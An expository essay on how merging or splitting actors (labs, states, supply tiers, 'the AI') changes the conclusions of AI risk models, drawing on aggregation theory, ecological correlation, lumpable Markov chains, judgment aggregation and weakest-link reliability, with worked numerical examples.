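# How the chosen unit of analysis changes conclusions in AI risk models

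## Units of analysis in AI risk models

Researchers who study AI risk often use models, which are simplified accounts, in equations or prose, of who builds AI, what those people want and how things could go wrong. They have to decide what counts as one actor in a model, such as a country, a company, a group of chip suppliers or "the AI". This choice can reverse the model's conclusion, even though it often takes no more than a sentence to state.

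Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the cases Gan calculates, faster research brings more danger, and a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that arrives earlier also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

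If a single decision-maker sets the pace for the whole industry, the model forecasts very slow development. One of the labs will get the prize at any pace, so the decision-maker gains almost nothing by hurrying and has to count all of the danger. When each lab chooses its own pace, the forecast is a race, because a lab that speeds up improves its odds of beating its rivals and counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The labs then get through the most dangerous period in 18 months instead of 69.

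The technology and the danger are the same in both versions. Gan presents the versions as different policies, with open competition in one and a common rule that binds every lab in the other. But a rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff is also roughly what a single owner of all three labs would choose. A modeller who treats the industry as one actor has therefore assumed the common rule without arguing for it.

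### Basic terms

The *unit of analysis* is what a modeller treats as a single item, with its own properties, choices or failure rate. *Aggregation* replaces several units with one that represents them all, and *disaggregation* does the reverse. A modeller treats a group as a *unitary actor* by giving it one set of beliefs, one set of goals and one decision. Many aggregates are not actors; for example, an analyst can add up the chips in a country without assuming that anyone controls them all.

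*Fragility* is the size of the loss that follows when one part of a system fails or changes course. Aggregation can make a system look more or less fragile than it is. *Hidden fragility* exists among the parts but does not show in the aggregated model. For example, Gan's three labs would all do better at the slow common pace, but each would gain by breaking away from it, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. A model that treats the industry as one actor misses this because it has no separate labs that could break the pledge.

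*Manufactured fragility* is fragility that appears in a model only because someone merged parts or left them out. For example, an analyst might draw five firms of equal size that make the same component as one box that either works or does not. When the box fails, the model shows a total loss of supply, but if the firms fail independently, one failure removes only a fifth of it. A *common cause* is one event or shared flaw that makes several units fail together, such as an earthquake under all five factories. If the firms have a common cause of failure, the single box may be accurate.

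Many of these models express danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time and across sources. If H is the total, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent.

### Unit, level and scope

Political scientists have used a related term, "level of analysis", in two senses. Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, points out that some scholars mean where the causes lie, while others mean the social entity under study. *“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis”* (2007) proposes a distinction in which the unit is what one studies and the level concerns how one studies it.

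A researcher can keep the lab as the unit of analysis and still look for the causes of its recklessness at several levels, from the ambition of its chief executive to the rivalry between the United States and China. Including causes from another level is fairly simple, as Ray notes, because it only requires adding variables. Combining a study of labs with a study of countries is harder, and comparing their statistical strength will not settle which study is better.

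Ray also observes that some units do not act. The international system, for example, has no goals and no behaviour to explain. The same is true of a group of chip suppliers, so an analyst who writes that "the supply chain will adapt" still has to identify a firm that will adapt.

A model's *scope* is what the modeller includes, which is a separate choice from which actors to merge. Gan covers domestic labs but leaves out the channel by which published research reaches foreign rivals. This omission limits the model's scope without merging any actors. Readers easily confuse the two choices because neither omitted nor merged parts are visible in the results.

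### Three kinds of model

Race models describe developers who trade speed against safety. They come from economic work on patent races, in which firms compete to invent something first. Gan cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens a developer's incentive to take care. The racers can be labs or states, and the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising includes both. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games and reports that blocs typically formed along national lines, with American firms siding with the American government and Chinese firms with China's. This gives modest support to treating a state and its labs as one player, because the evidence is what three facilitators remembered of role-play. The facilitators also saw firms stress safety to governments while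 often neglecting it internally, which a model with one player per country would leave out.

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI through *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. A regulator can detect large data centres, keep chips away from particular users and measure quantities. A few firms also dominate key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing very fine circuit patterns. Analysts often divide this chain into *supply tiers*, grouping suppliers by their number of steps from the finished chip.

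Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that they merge some units. They call any amount of compute a "cluster" if it can be viewed as a single system, even when the chips are far apart. They also use "policymaker" for governments, decision-makers at AI companies and standards bodies, mainly to balance abstraction and precision. Treating distant chips as one cluster seems harmless for someone who only wants to estimate how large a model they could train. "Policymaker" is a riskier merger because it covers both an official who wants to slow a lab down and the executive who runs that lab.

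Misalignment threat models describe AI systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend, and the damage that could follow. Their main actor is often just "the AI". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sketches the argument for one such claim, that a catastrophe for civilisation follows if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with current techniques. The first step in the paper's method is to identify the system the argument is about, which is awkward here because the argument concerns a whole category of systems rather than a particular one.

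"The AI" in such a claim can cover the products of several developers and many *instances*, which are running copies of a model, each with its own conversation or task. Race models often contain a small misalignment model too. Gan interprets the hazard as the danger of misalignment and gives each lab a single AI frontier, with one level of capability and one hazard rate at any moment. So even the version with three rival labs does not distinguish between the AI systems or instances within a lab.

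The table lists common units and what a modeller merges by using each one. The last column applies Ray's point that some units do not act.

| Kind of model | Unit | What lies inside it | Does the unit make choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The AI industry | Rival labs with separate owners | Only if something binds the labs together |
| Race | A state | Leaders, agencies, armed forces, domestic labs | Through its government |
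| Race | A lab | Executives, investors, research and safety staff | Through its management |
| Compute governance | A supply tier | Separate firms and their factories | No |
| Compute governance | A country's compute | Data centres with different owners, chips from different makers | No, but the owners do |
| Compute governance | A cluster | Often thousands of chips, sometimes in several places | No, but its operator does |
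| Misalignment | "The AI" | Models from different developers, many instances of each | Disputed |

### Where the worry comes from

Worry about merged actors is much older than AI risk modelling. Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, complained that scholars of world politics switched between the international system, nations, pressure groups and individuals as it suited them. He compared the choice of level to the choice of a map projection. A Mercator map becomes more distorted towards the poles and a polar map towards the equator, but each is accurate enough for certain purposes.

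Singer argued that looking at the international system as a whole tends to make states seem alike. The observer assumes that they all want roughly the same thing and ignores what happens inside them, treating each state as a "billiard ball." Such a model is easy to handle and predicts reasonably well, but it gives only correlations. Explaining why a state responded as it did requires looking inside it. Singer thought that studying states one by one explains more. However, close observers exaggerate the differences between states and are prone to find virtues in their own country and vices in its adversary.

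Findings from the two levels also can't be combined directly. In a conflict between two great powers, one might propose at the system level that the world tends to divide into two camps, and at the state level that a great power in such a conflict presses its weaker neighbours to join it. Both statements are about the same events, but each needs its own test, and someone has to translate one into the terms of the other before combining them. Singer therefore allowed scholars to use different levels in different studies, but not to switch levels within a study. A forecaster breaks this rule by counting China as one player when estimating its speed and as a dozen labs when estimating how well it keeps secrets.

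Some theorists doubt that looking inside the state improves a model. Ray quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that a theory of a state's bureaucracy cannot replace one that treats the state as an actor, just as a theory of firms cannot replace a theory of markets. Mixing up firms and markets in that way was, Waltz wrote, "a mistake no competent economist would make". But the comparison with economics supports Waltz less than it seems to. As Ray recounts, some economists grew dissatisfied with treating the firm as a perfectly efficient black box, and this helped produce principal–agent theory, which studies incentives inside the firm.

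The other root of the worry is statistical. In 1950 Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 United States census to compare birthplace with illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Across persons, foreign birth and illiteracy have a correlation of 0.118. About 9.9 per cent of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1 per cent of the native-born. Across states, the correlation is −0.526: the more immigrants a state had, the lower its illiteracy tended to be. Across the nine large census divisions it is −0.619. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data. Their corrected state figure is −0.46, so the sign stands.)

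Both correlations are correct, because the positive one is across individuals and the negative one is across states. Immigrants were more often illiterate than natives, but they tended to settle in states where the natives were unusually literate. Two invented states of 1,000 people each illustrate this. In State A, 30 of the 300 immigrants and 7 of the 700 natives are illiterate. In State B, 6 of the 50 immigrants and 76 of the 950 natives are illiterate. Immigrants have the higher illiteracy rate in each state and in the two combined (10.3 per cent against 5.0). Yet the overall rate is 3.7 per cent in State A, which has six times as many immigrants, and 8.2 per cent in State B.

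Robinson put the relation into an equation, which one can rearrange as follows:

r = η_X · η_Y · r_e + √(1 − η_X²) · √(1 − η_Y²) · r_w

Here r is the correlation across all persons, r_e the correlation across areas, and r_w the average correlation among persons within the same area. Each η measures how strongly one of the two traits clusters by area, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation. Because r depends on r_w and the two η values as well as r_e, it cannot be recovered from r_e alone. A state's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people but not the number who are both, so many different populations fit the same totals.

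The size of the areas also affects the correlation. In the same census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate is 0.203 across persons, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *Geographic Variation in Personality is Associated With Fertility Across the United States* notes that the pattern of results often changes when researchers move to larger or smaller areas.

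Scholars now use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups. People can also take Robinson's lesson too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a belief among epidemiologists that findings about individuals are intrinsically truer than findings about groups. They are truer only of individuals, so someone who wants to know which states need more teachers should look at the rates for states.

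AI risk models inherit both problems. A table of chips by country has Robinson's problem, since it gives each country's total but not who controls the chips or what they do with them. Gan's three labs are closer to Singer's billiard balls. Merging the labs changed the forecast even though no data had been averaged, because rivals respond to one another and a single actor has no rival to respond to. The choice of unit therefore matters more here than it did for the census, where regrouping the states could change a correlation but not how anyone in the model behaved.

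The AI safety literature already covers part of the problem, which is that assessors can overlook danger by examining only one component or agent. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "abstraction error" as reaching a wrong conclusion by treating a partial or simplified unit, such as a component tested alone, as enough to judge the risk of a whole system and organisation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) similarly lists failures that arise when AI systems interact and that no single agent would produce.

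Merging several actors into one unit can hide fragility that exists or suggest fragility that does not. If an assessor treats an industry as a single actor, the model leaves out the possibility that one lab breaks a shared pledge, and a government may rely on an agreement that one lab can wreck. If an assessor treats five suppliers as one, they look like a single point of failure, and a government may spend heavily to guard a chokepoint that other firms could route around. The question of when merging actors causes each error applies to race models, compute governance and misalignment alike.

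## When a group can be modelled as one actor

Merging a group into one actor is harmless if it doesn't change the model's results. Hannan (1972), in *Approaches to the Aggregation Problem*, calls aggregation consistent if two ways of predicting a group's behaviour give the same total. An analyst can predict each member's behaviour and add up the predictions, or add up the members' data first and predict the total from that.

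Few models pass this test. Hannan cites theorems proving that, without very strong assumptions, consistency requires every relation in the model to be linear. Suppose each lab's accident risk is the square of its speed. Two labs at speed 5 produce 25 units of risk each, or 50 in all. If one slows to 1 and the other speeds up to 9, total speed is still 10 but total risk is 82, so an analyst who knows only the total speed cannot work out the risk. Linear relations may not be enough either. If one lab's risk rises by 1 unit for each unit of speed and the other's by 3, total risk depends on how speed is divided between them.

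Exact aggregation requires a group's members to behave alike in every respect that the model uses, though they can differ in any other way. For example, two labs with different products and owners can count as the same kind of lab in a model that only forecasts when they will start racing.

### Exact merging

The condition has a precise form for Markov chains, which model a system that moves between a fixed list of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose we sort the states into blocks and track only the current block. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call the original chain *lumpable* if the sequence of blocks is also a Markov chain for every starting point, with the same transition probabilities each time.

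Let p(s → B) be the total probability of moving from state s to any of the states in block B. Kemeny and Snell prove that a chain is lumpable if and only if, for every pair of blocks A and B and any two states s and s′ in A,

p(s → B) = p(s′ → B)

These shared values are the transition probabilities of the merged chain. Kemeny and Snell illustrate the condition with the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, nice or snowy. The chance of a nice day tomorrow is the same after rain as after snow, so one can merge rain and snow into "bad weather". Merging nice days with snowy ones does not work, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a snowy day with probability 1/4.

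A quick way to find valid blocks is to look for symmetry. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) points out that swapping the labels "rain" and "snow" in the Oz example changes no transition probability, which is enough to justify merging the two states. Similarly, if swapping any two labs would change no number in the model, the modeller only needs to track how many labs are racing. For three labs, that count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so treating them as a single actor that either races or does not is a further simplification.

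As an example of a group that can't be modelled as one actor, suppose that 100 labs have paused their most dangerous work. Half are cautious, and each resumes racing with probability 0.1 a month. The other half are eager, and each resumes with probability 0.5 a month. Labs that resume never pause again. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Month | Cautious labs still paused at the start | Eager labs still paused at the start | Share of paused labs that resume |
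|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 15.7 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A modeller who merges these labs into a typical "rival" can't give that rival a fixed rate of leaving the pause, because the average rate falls from 0.30 in the first month to about 0.24 in the second, and continues towards 0.10 as the eager labs leave. A model that uses 0.30 throughout predicts that about 1 lab in 100 will still be paused after a year, when the true figure is 14 in 100. Someone who saw only the totals might also conclude that the labs were becoming more committed to the pause, although no lab's commitment had changed.

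Failures like this are normal. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property. The merged process may then depend on earlier steps as well as the current one, and *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) says that a fixed number of earlier steps is rarely enough. The example is easy to repair by splitting the paused labs into two blocks, cautious and eager, each with its own fixed rate.

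Merging a group into one actor can also be valid from some starting points but not others, a property called weak lumpability. If all 100 labs had started out cautious, a single rate of 0.1 would have been exactly right. A merged model can therefore fit one period well and fail in the next because the mix of members has changed.

### Approximate merging

Real labs are never exactly alike, so modellers also need to know how much difference they can ignore. In *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) studied "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the members of each group affect one another strongly but affect other groups only weakly. In a square table of these influences, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal and everything else is close to zero.

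Simon and Ando represented such a system as a set of independent groups plus an aggregate system with one variable for each group. Over a short period, an analyst can study each group as if the others did not exist. Over a longer period, the members of each group settle into steady proportions, so one number per group is enough to follow the whole system.

A change to the pause example shows why this works. Suppose that each month a lab that stays paused has a 40 per cent chance of switching from cautious to eager or back, and that labs seldom resume, with a monthly probability of 0.01 when cautious and 0.05 when eager. The merged rate starts at 0.030 and settles at 0.0299. An eager lab is still five times as likely to resume as a cautious one, but labs switch between cautious and eager much faster than they resume, so the mix stays close to half and half. Without the switching, the merged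 rate would slowly fall to 0.01.

The approximation is temporarily inaccurate after a shock. If some event made every lab eager at once, the merged rate would jump to 0.05, then drop to 0.034 a month later and 0.031 the month after. A forecaster could ignore this spike when forecasting the next ten years, but not the next month.

Later researchers worked out how large the error can be. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* credits Courtois with doing this for Markov chains in 1977 and extends the method to other systems. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) compares two calculations, much as Hannan does. The first moves the merged system forward one step and then divides the result among the members, while the second divides first and then moves the members. The difference between the results measures how much merging distorts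 each step.

### When a group has goals

Representing the merged rival above required only a rate. Modelling a group as a unitary actor also requires giving it beliefs and goals, and the group may not have a consistent set of either, even if its members are sensible.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the best-known example. Suppose a lab's three directors have to decide whether to release a new model now, delay it for six months or cancel it. Director A ranks release first, then delay, then cancellation. Director B ranks delay first, then cancellation, then release. Director C ranks cancellation first, then release, and puts delay last because C thinks it would cost money without making the model safer.

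Directors A and C outvote B for release over delay. A and B outvote C for delay over cancellation, and B and C outvote A for cancellation over release. The board's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and the order of voting decides the outcome. If the board first chooses between release and delay and then compares the winner with cancellation, it cancels the model. If it first chooses between delay and cancellation and then compares the winner with release, it releases the model. A modeller who inferred the lab's goals from one of these meetings could mispredict the next decision, even if no director had changed their mind.

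The cycle cannot arise if the directors agree on how to line up the options, say from boldest to most cautious, and each prefers options closer to their own favourite. The middle director's favourite then beats every alternative, and a modeller can treat the board as if it were that director. C fails the second condition by ranking both extremes above the middle option.

A group's beliefs can be inconsistent too. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) analyses a problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges, and calls it the discursive dilemma. Suppose the directors agree to release a model if and only if it is both safe enough and secure against theft. They vote as follows.

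| Director | Safe enough? | Secure against theft? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other: the model is safe, it is secure, the lab should release any model that is both, and the lab should not release this one. The lab withholds the model if the board votes only on release, but releases it if the board votes on safety and security and then applies its rule. The same three directors can therefore make either decision without changing their opinions.

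In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if three conditions hold, namely that the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

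List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any method that turns the members' judgments into a collective set and that meets three requirements:

- It accepts every combination of judgments, as long as each member is rational.
- It gives no member special weight.
- It treats all propositions in the same way, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

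No such method always produces a collective set that is complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction.

Groups still act by giving up one of these demands. Many give someone authority to settle conflicts, as companies do with their directors. Some vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion from the results. Others have members who happen to line up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the group the middle member's view on every question.

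A group can also require a larger majority and leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency when the group votes on k propositions. The board in the table votes on three, so it would need more than two-thirds, which for three directors means unanimity. It would then have no collective view on safety, security or release.

To model a lab as one actor, one has to know how it decides as well as what its members think. *Collective Wisdom* similarly argues that an expert panel can count as an agent because it has a procedure for forming joint judgments, whereas a random crowd of pedestrians has none. By this standard, a lab with a working board can be an actor, but "the AI industry" is more like the crowd unless some agreement or regulator binds its members. Graham Allison's models explain government decisions in more detail,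 through the routines and bargaining that produce them.

Some philosophers go further and conclude from the dilemma that groups have minds of their own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this after what it describes as the first empirical test of the argument. It argues that the dilemma bears on how institutions should be designed but leaves open what groups are. A modeller can make forecasts without settling this dispute, as long as the group's decisions are stable enough to predict.

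### The representative individual

Economists have long treated millions of consumers as one "representative individual" whose purchases equal their combined purchases. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this practice is unjustified and often gives wrong answers, even when the representative's choices exactly match the group's combined choices.

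Kirman cites a numerical example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, in which two consumers face two situations with different prices and incomes. The representative consumer's choices match the pair's combined purchases in both situations. The representative prefers the first situation, but both consumers prefer the second. This can happen because economists infer the representative's preferences from total purchases, which do not record who got what. A model that treats a group as one actor can therefore predict the group's behaviour correctly and still be unreliable for judging whether a policy makes its members better off. In AI risk, such a model could correctly predict how much computing power an industry will buy and still be wrong about whether its labs would welcome a rule that slowed them all.

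Kirman also warns against using a representative to forecast the effects of a policy. He cites an economic model by Kupiec and Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The requirements constrain only some investors, so a representative investor who matched the market before the requirements changed no longer matches it afterwards. Similarly, if a safety rule applied only to the largest AI developers, a model that treated the industry as one actor and was fitted to past behaviour would forecast the response poorly, because the rule would change the behaviour of some developers and not others.

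A group can be hard to model as one actor even when its members are very similar. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the total demand of consumers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can still behave in nearly any way, with several equilibria or none that are stable. So similarity between AI labs is not enough to justify modelling them as one actor. This does not contradict Simon and Ando, who relied on weak links between groups rather than on similar members.

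The conditions that guarantee a representative are strict. Kirman reports Thomas Stoker's view that the idea makes sense in two cases: when everyone decides based only on group totals, or when everyone responds to a change by the same amount. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative can have preferences of the same form as the members' only if the members' utility is linear in what they receive, which would rule out, for example, anyone who is risk-averse.

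When a representative-agent model fails a test against data, the economist cannot tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or the group did not behave like one person. Some economists respond by giving the representative increasingly elaborate motives. In the first pause example, a modeller could keep the merged rival in the model by assuming that it grows more patient every month. The model would then fit perfectly, but it would not describe any actual lab.

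Differences between members can also make a group easier to predict than its members. If all consumers switch products at the same price, total demand jumps at that price, but if they switch at different prices, it changes smoothly. Kirman describes a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which sufficiently varied consumers produce well-behaved total demand even if they do not maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. A group's predictable behaviour is therefore not evidence of a common goal.

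### The case for coarse models

Despite these objections, it can make sense to model a group as one actor, because modelling its members separately is often impossible or makes the forecast worse. A model of three labs needs 9 parameters if each lab has one for its own rate and one for its response to each rival. A model of ten labs needs 100. There have been too few frontier labs, over too few years, to estimate that many parameters well, and firm-level data on their suppliers are often missing. A model that treats the labs as one actor and gets a single rate roughly right may forecast better than a detailed model with dozens of guessed parameters.

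"Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?" (Grunfeld and Griliches, 1960) reported two cases in which an equation for a total explained it better than the equations for its parts did. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) treats these results as needing explanation, since data on the parts contain all the information in the total and more. If the equations for the parts were correct and precisely estimated, adding them up could not do worse than the equation for the total. The equation for the total does better when the equations for the parts leave something out or use poor data, and the resulting errors shrink or cancel in the total.

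Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, examined one such omission in American manufacturing by comparing how fast firms had grown with how much they spent on research relative to their output. Within each of four industries, growth explained 2 to 4 per cent of the differences between firms, with coefficients between about 2 and 6. Across the four industry averages, it explained 99 per cent, with a coefficient of 107. Four averages are a very small sample, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

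The firms responded to growth in much the same way across industries. Pakes therefore attributes the gap to an omitted variable that is the same for every firm in an industry and tends to accompany fast growth. The aggregate equation captures this variable's effect, so it predicts well which industries will spend most. But its estimate of how a single firm would respond to faster growth would be wrong by a factor of roughly 25. An aggregate equation can therefore be better for forecasting but much worse for planning an intervention.

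Other tests of the Grunfeld–Griliches finding have given mixed results. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) compared both approaches for employment in 40 British industries. The aggregate equation did slightly better for manufacturing alone, but the separate equations did much better for the whole economy. For inflation in the euro area, *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2020) cites a 2003 study in which adding up country forecasts worked better than forecasting the total.

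*Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) gives a formula that helps explain why the results vary. When an analyst forecasts a total of N countries from T periods of aggregate data, the squared error is of the order of

s² log² p / (NT) + |H|² + 1/N

The first term is the error from estimating the equation, which shrinks as data accumulate. Here p is the number of possible predictors and s is the number that matter. The second term is the error from using a single equation that ignores differences between countries, and more data may not reduce it. The last term comes from events peculiar to one country, which tend to cancel out across many countries. Coarse models therefore do best when a group has many similar members and there is little data on each.

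Data on frontier AI labs are scarce, which favours modelling them as a group, but there are too few labs for most of their individual errors to cancel out. If 100 firms of equal size have independent errors, the proportional error in their total is a tenth of the error for one firm. With three equal labs it is 58 per cent, and if their shares are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, it is 73 per cent. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, similarly conclude that aggregate data can give better estimates of how members respond than data on a few members, if the conditions that drive the members' behaviour move together and no member dominates. They expect the gains to be limited because a few large firms dominate many industries, and they see little reason to aggregate when nearly all the data on members are available.

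A total can also reveal a danger that is hard to see in its parts. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* cites Clive Granger's 1987 observation that a shared influence can dominate a total even if it hardly matters to any member. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has its own random ups and downs, plus a shared movement one-tenth as large. The shared movement accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance for any one firm but 91 per cent for the total, because the firms' own movements mostly cancel out. An assessor who studied the firms one by one could dismiss the shared movement as noise and miss the main threat to the group.

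### Tests for a unitary-actor model

A reader can check any model that treats a group as one actor with a few questions, most of which need no mathematics.

1. **Does splitting the actor change the decision?** Divide it into two kinds of member, such as cautious and eager labs, and run the model again. If a government would choose the same policy either way, the simpler version is good enough.
2. **How long do the differences last?** Moods within a lab may even out in weeks, but differences in ownership or national law can last for decades. A merged model is safer if the differences fade well within the forecast period.
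3. **Do the members respond to one another?** If they do, as Gan's rival labs did, a merged model is likely to mislead.
4. **Who decides, and how?** If nobody can name a person or procedure that settles disagreements, the group can have a total or an average in the model, but it should not have goals.
5. **Does the policy affect every member equally?** If it binds only some of them, past behaviour of the whole group is a poor guide to its response.
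6. **Is the model judging what is good for the group?** If so, check what each member would prefer, because Jerison's example rules out relying on the merged actor's preferences.
7. **Would a finer model predict better?** Compare the two on data that the modeller did not use to build either one. If there are no such data, run both and treat any disagreement between them as part of the uncertainty.

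## How merging and splitting actors changes computed risk

Suppose that each of five labs has a 5 per cent chance of a serious safety failure next year, and that the labs fail independently. An analyst who merges them into one typical lab gets a risk of 5 per cent. If a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, the true risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If a disaster happens only when all five fail, the risk is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. The merged estimate is less than a quarter of the true risk in the first case and 160,000 times the true risk in the second.

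### Weakest link, best shot and sum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described these cases in a 1983 paper on public goods, such as flood protection, which everyone in a community enjoys whether or not they helped pay. Under a *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min(x_i), where x_i is one member's contribution and X is what the community gets. Under a *best-shot* rule, the largest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets, and under a *sum* rule, the total of all contributions does.

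In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the three rules to systems that can fail, using the example of a city under attack. The weakest-link rule applies if attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point. The best-shot rule applies if the city has several walls and only the highest matters. The sum rule applies to a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' total effort.

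AI safety has examples of the weakest-link, best-shot and sum rules. If several labs hold equally dangerous models, thieves need to break into only one, so security follows the weakest-link rule. The search for a safety technique that every lab can copy is closer to the best-shot rule, because one success is enough. The sum rule applies to harm that accumulates from many small accidents.

Merging actors is safest under the sum rule. Five labs that each have a 5 per cent annual risk of failure together average 0.25 failures a year, whether they fail independently or all at once. An analyst who needs only the average can therefore treat them as one unit.

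Many real cases fall between these rules. Cornes (2007) studies "weaker link" and "better shot" situations, which include Hirshleifer's rules as extreme cases. If a disaster requires at least two of the five labs to fail, its probability is 2.3 per cent, and if it requires three, 0.12 per cent. Merging the labs into one with a 5 per cent risk understates the danger when one failure is enough but overstates it when two are needed.

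It can also be unclear whether a system has a weakest link at all. Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods everyone once it passes the lowest dyke. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an owner could also build a wall inland. If two people share a square island, each has coast equal to two sides of the square to protect. One owner can stay dry whatever the other does by building a third side along the boundary.

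An analyst who leaves out the inland wall will overstate fragility. A shared dyke needs only four sides of wall while separate protection needs five, so Brooks does not conclude that the owners should always protect themselves separately. In AI, a company can pay for its own defences against hackers who use a model stolen from someone else, but it cannot separately protect itself from a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

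### How the rule affects effort

Labs also choose how much safety work to do, and their choices depend on how their efforts combine. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that countries and companies may invest too little in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. This concern fits the sum and best-shot rules better than the weakest-link rule, under which a lab that skimps also lowers its own protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) ran experiments that confirmed the theoretical prediction that people free-ride least under weakest link and most under best shot.

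Varian's model can be used to work out how merging affects these choices. Suppose that x units of effort reduce the chance of failure to e^(−x), that each unit costs a lab c, and that the lab would lose v if the system failed. The lab adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it saves in expected losses, which happens when the chance of failure has fallen to c/v. Suppose also that the five labs have the same v but different values of c, so that c/v is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent.

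Under the sum rule, the lab with the lowest cost works until the risk is 1 per cent, and the others do nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the lab with the highest cost stops when the risk is 9 per cent, and extra work by the others would be wasted. The risk could be even higher, because no lab gains by doing more than the least careful one.

A single owner of all five labs would count the losses at every lab. Under the sum rule, this owner would have the cheapest lab keep making improvements until the risk fell to 0.2 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule, the owner would have to pay for each improvement at all five labs and would stop when the risk reached 5 per cent.

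| How efforts combine | Risk with five separate labs | Risk with one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1% | 0.2% |
| Weakest link | 9% or more | 5% |

Merging the labs into one decision-maker understates the risk under both rules, because the single owner has no one to free-ride on and can make the least careful lab do more. Modelling five separate labs with average costs would also be wrong, because it would give a risk of 5 per cent under either rule, when the risk depends on the lowest-cost lab under one rule and the highest-cost lab under the other.

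Varian finds that when agents' safety costs differ, adding agents makes a system more reliable under the sum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with unusually low costs. It makes the system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the group is also more likely to include someone with unusually high costs. If the agents are identical, adding more does not change reliability under either rule.

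### Common causes of failure

The figure of 3 in 10 million assumed that the labs fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each lab's failure chance comes from one shared flaw, such as a bug in software that all five use. The flaw has a 0.5 per cent chance of bringing down every lab at once, and each lab has a separate 4.5 per cent chance of failing by itself. The chance that all five fail is then

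0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045⁵ ≈ 0.005

This is about 0.5 per cent, some 16,000 times higher than for independent labs. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of sharing.

| Share of each lab's failure chance that comes from the common cause | Chance that at least one lab fails | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 1% | 22.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
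| 50% | 14.1% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

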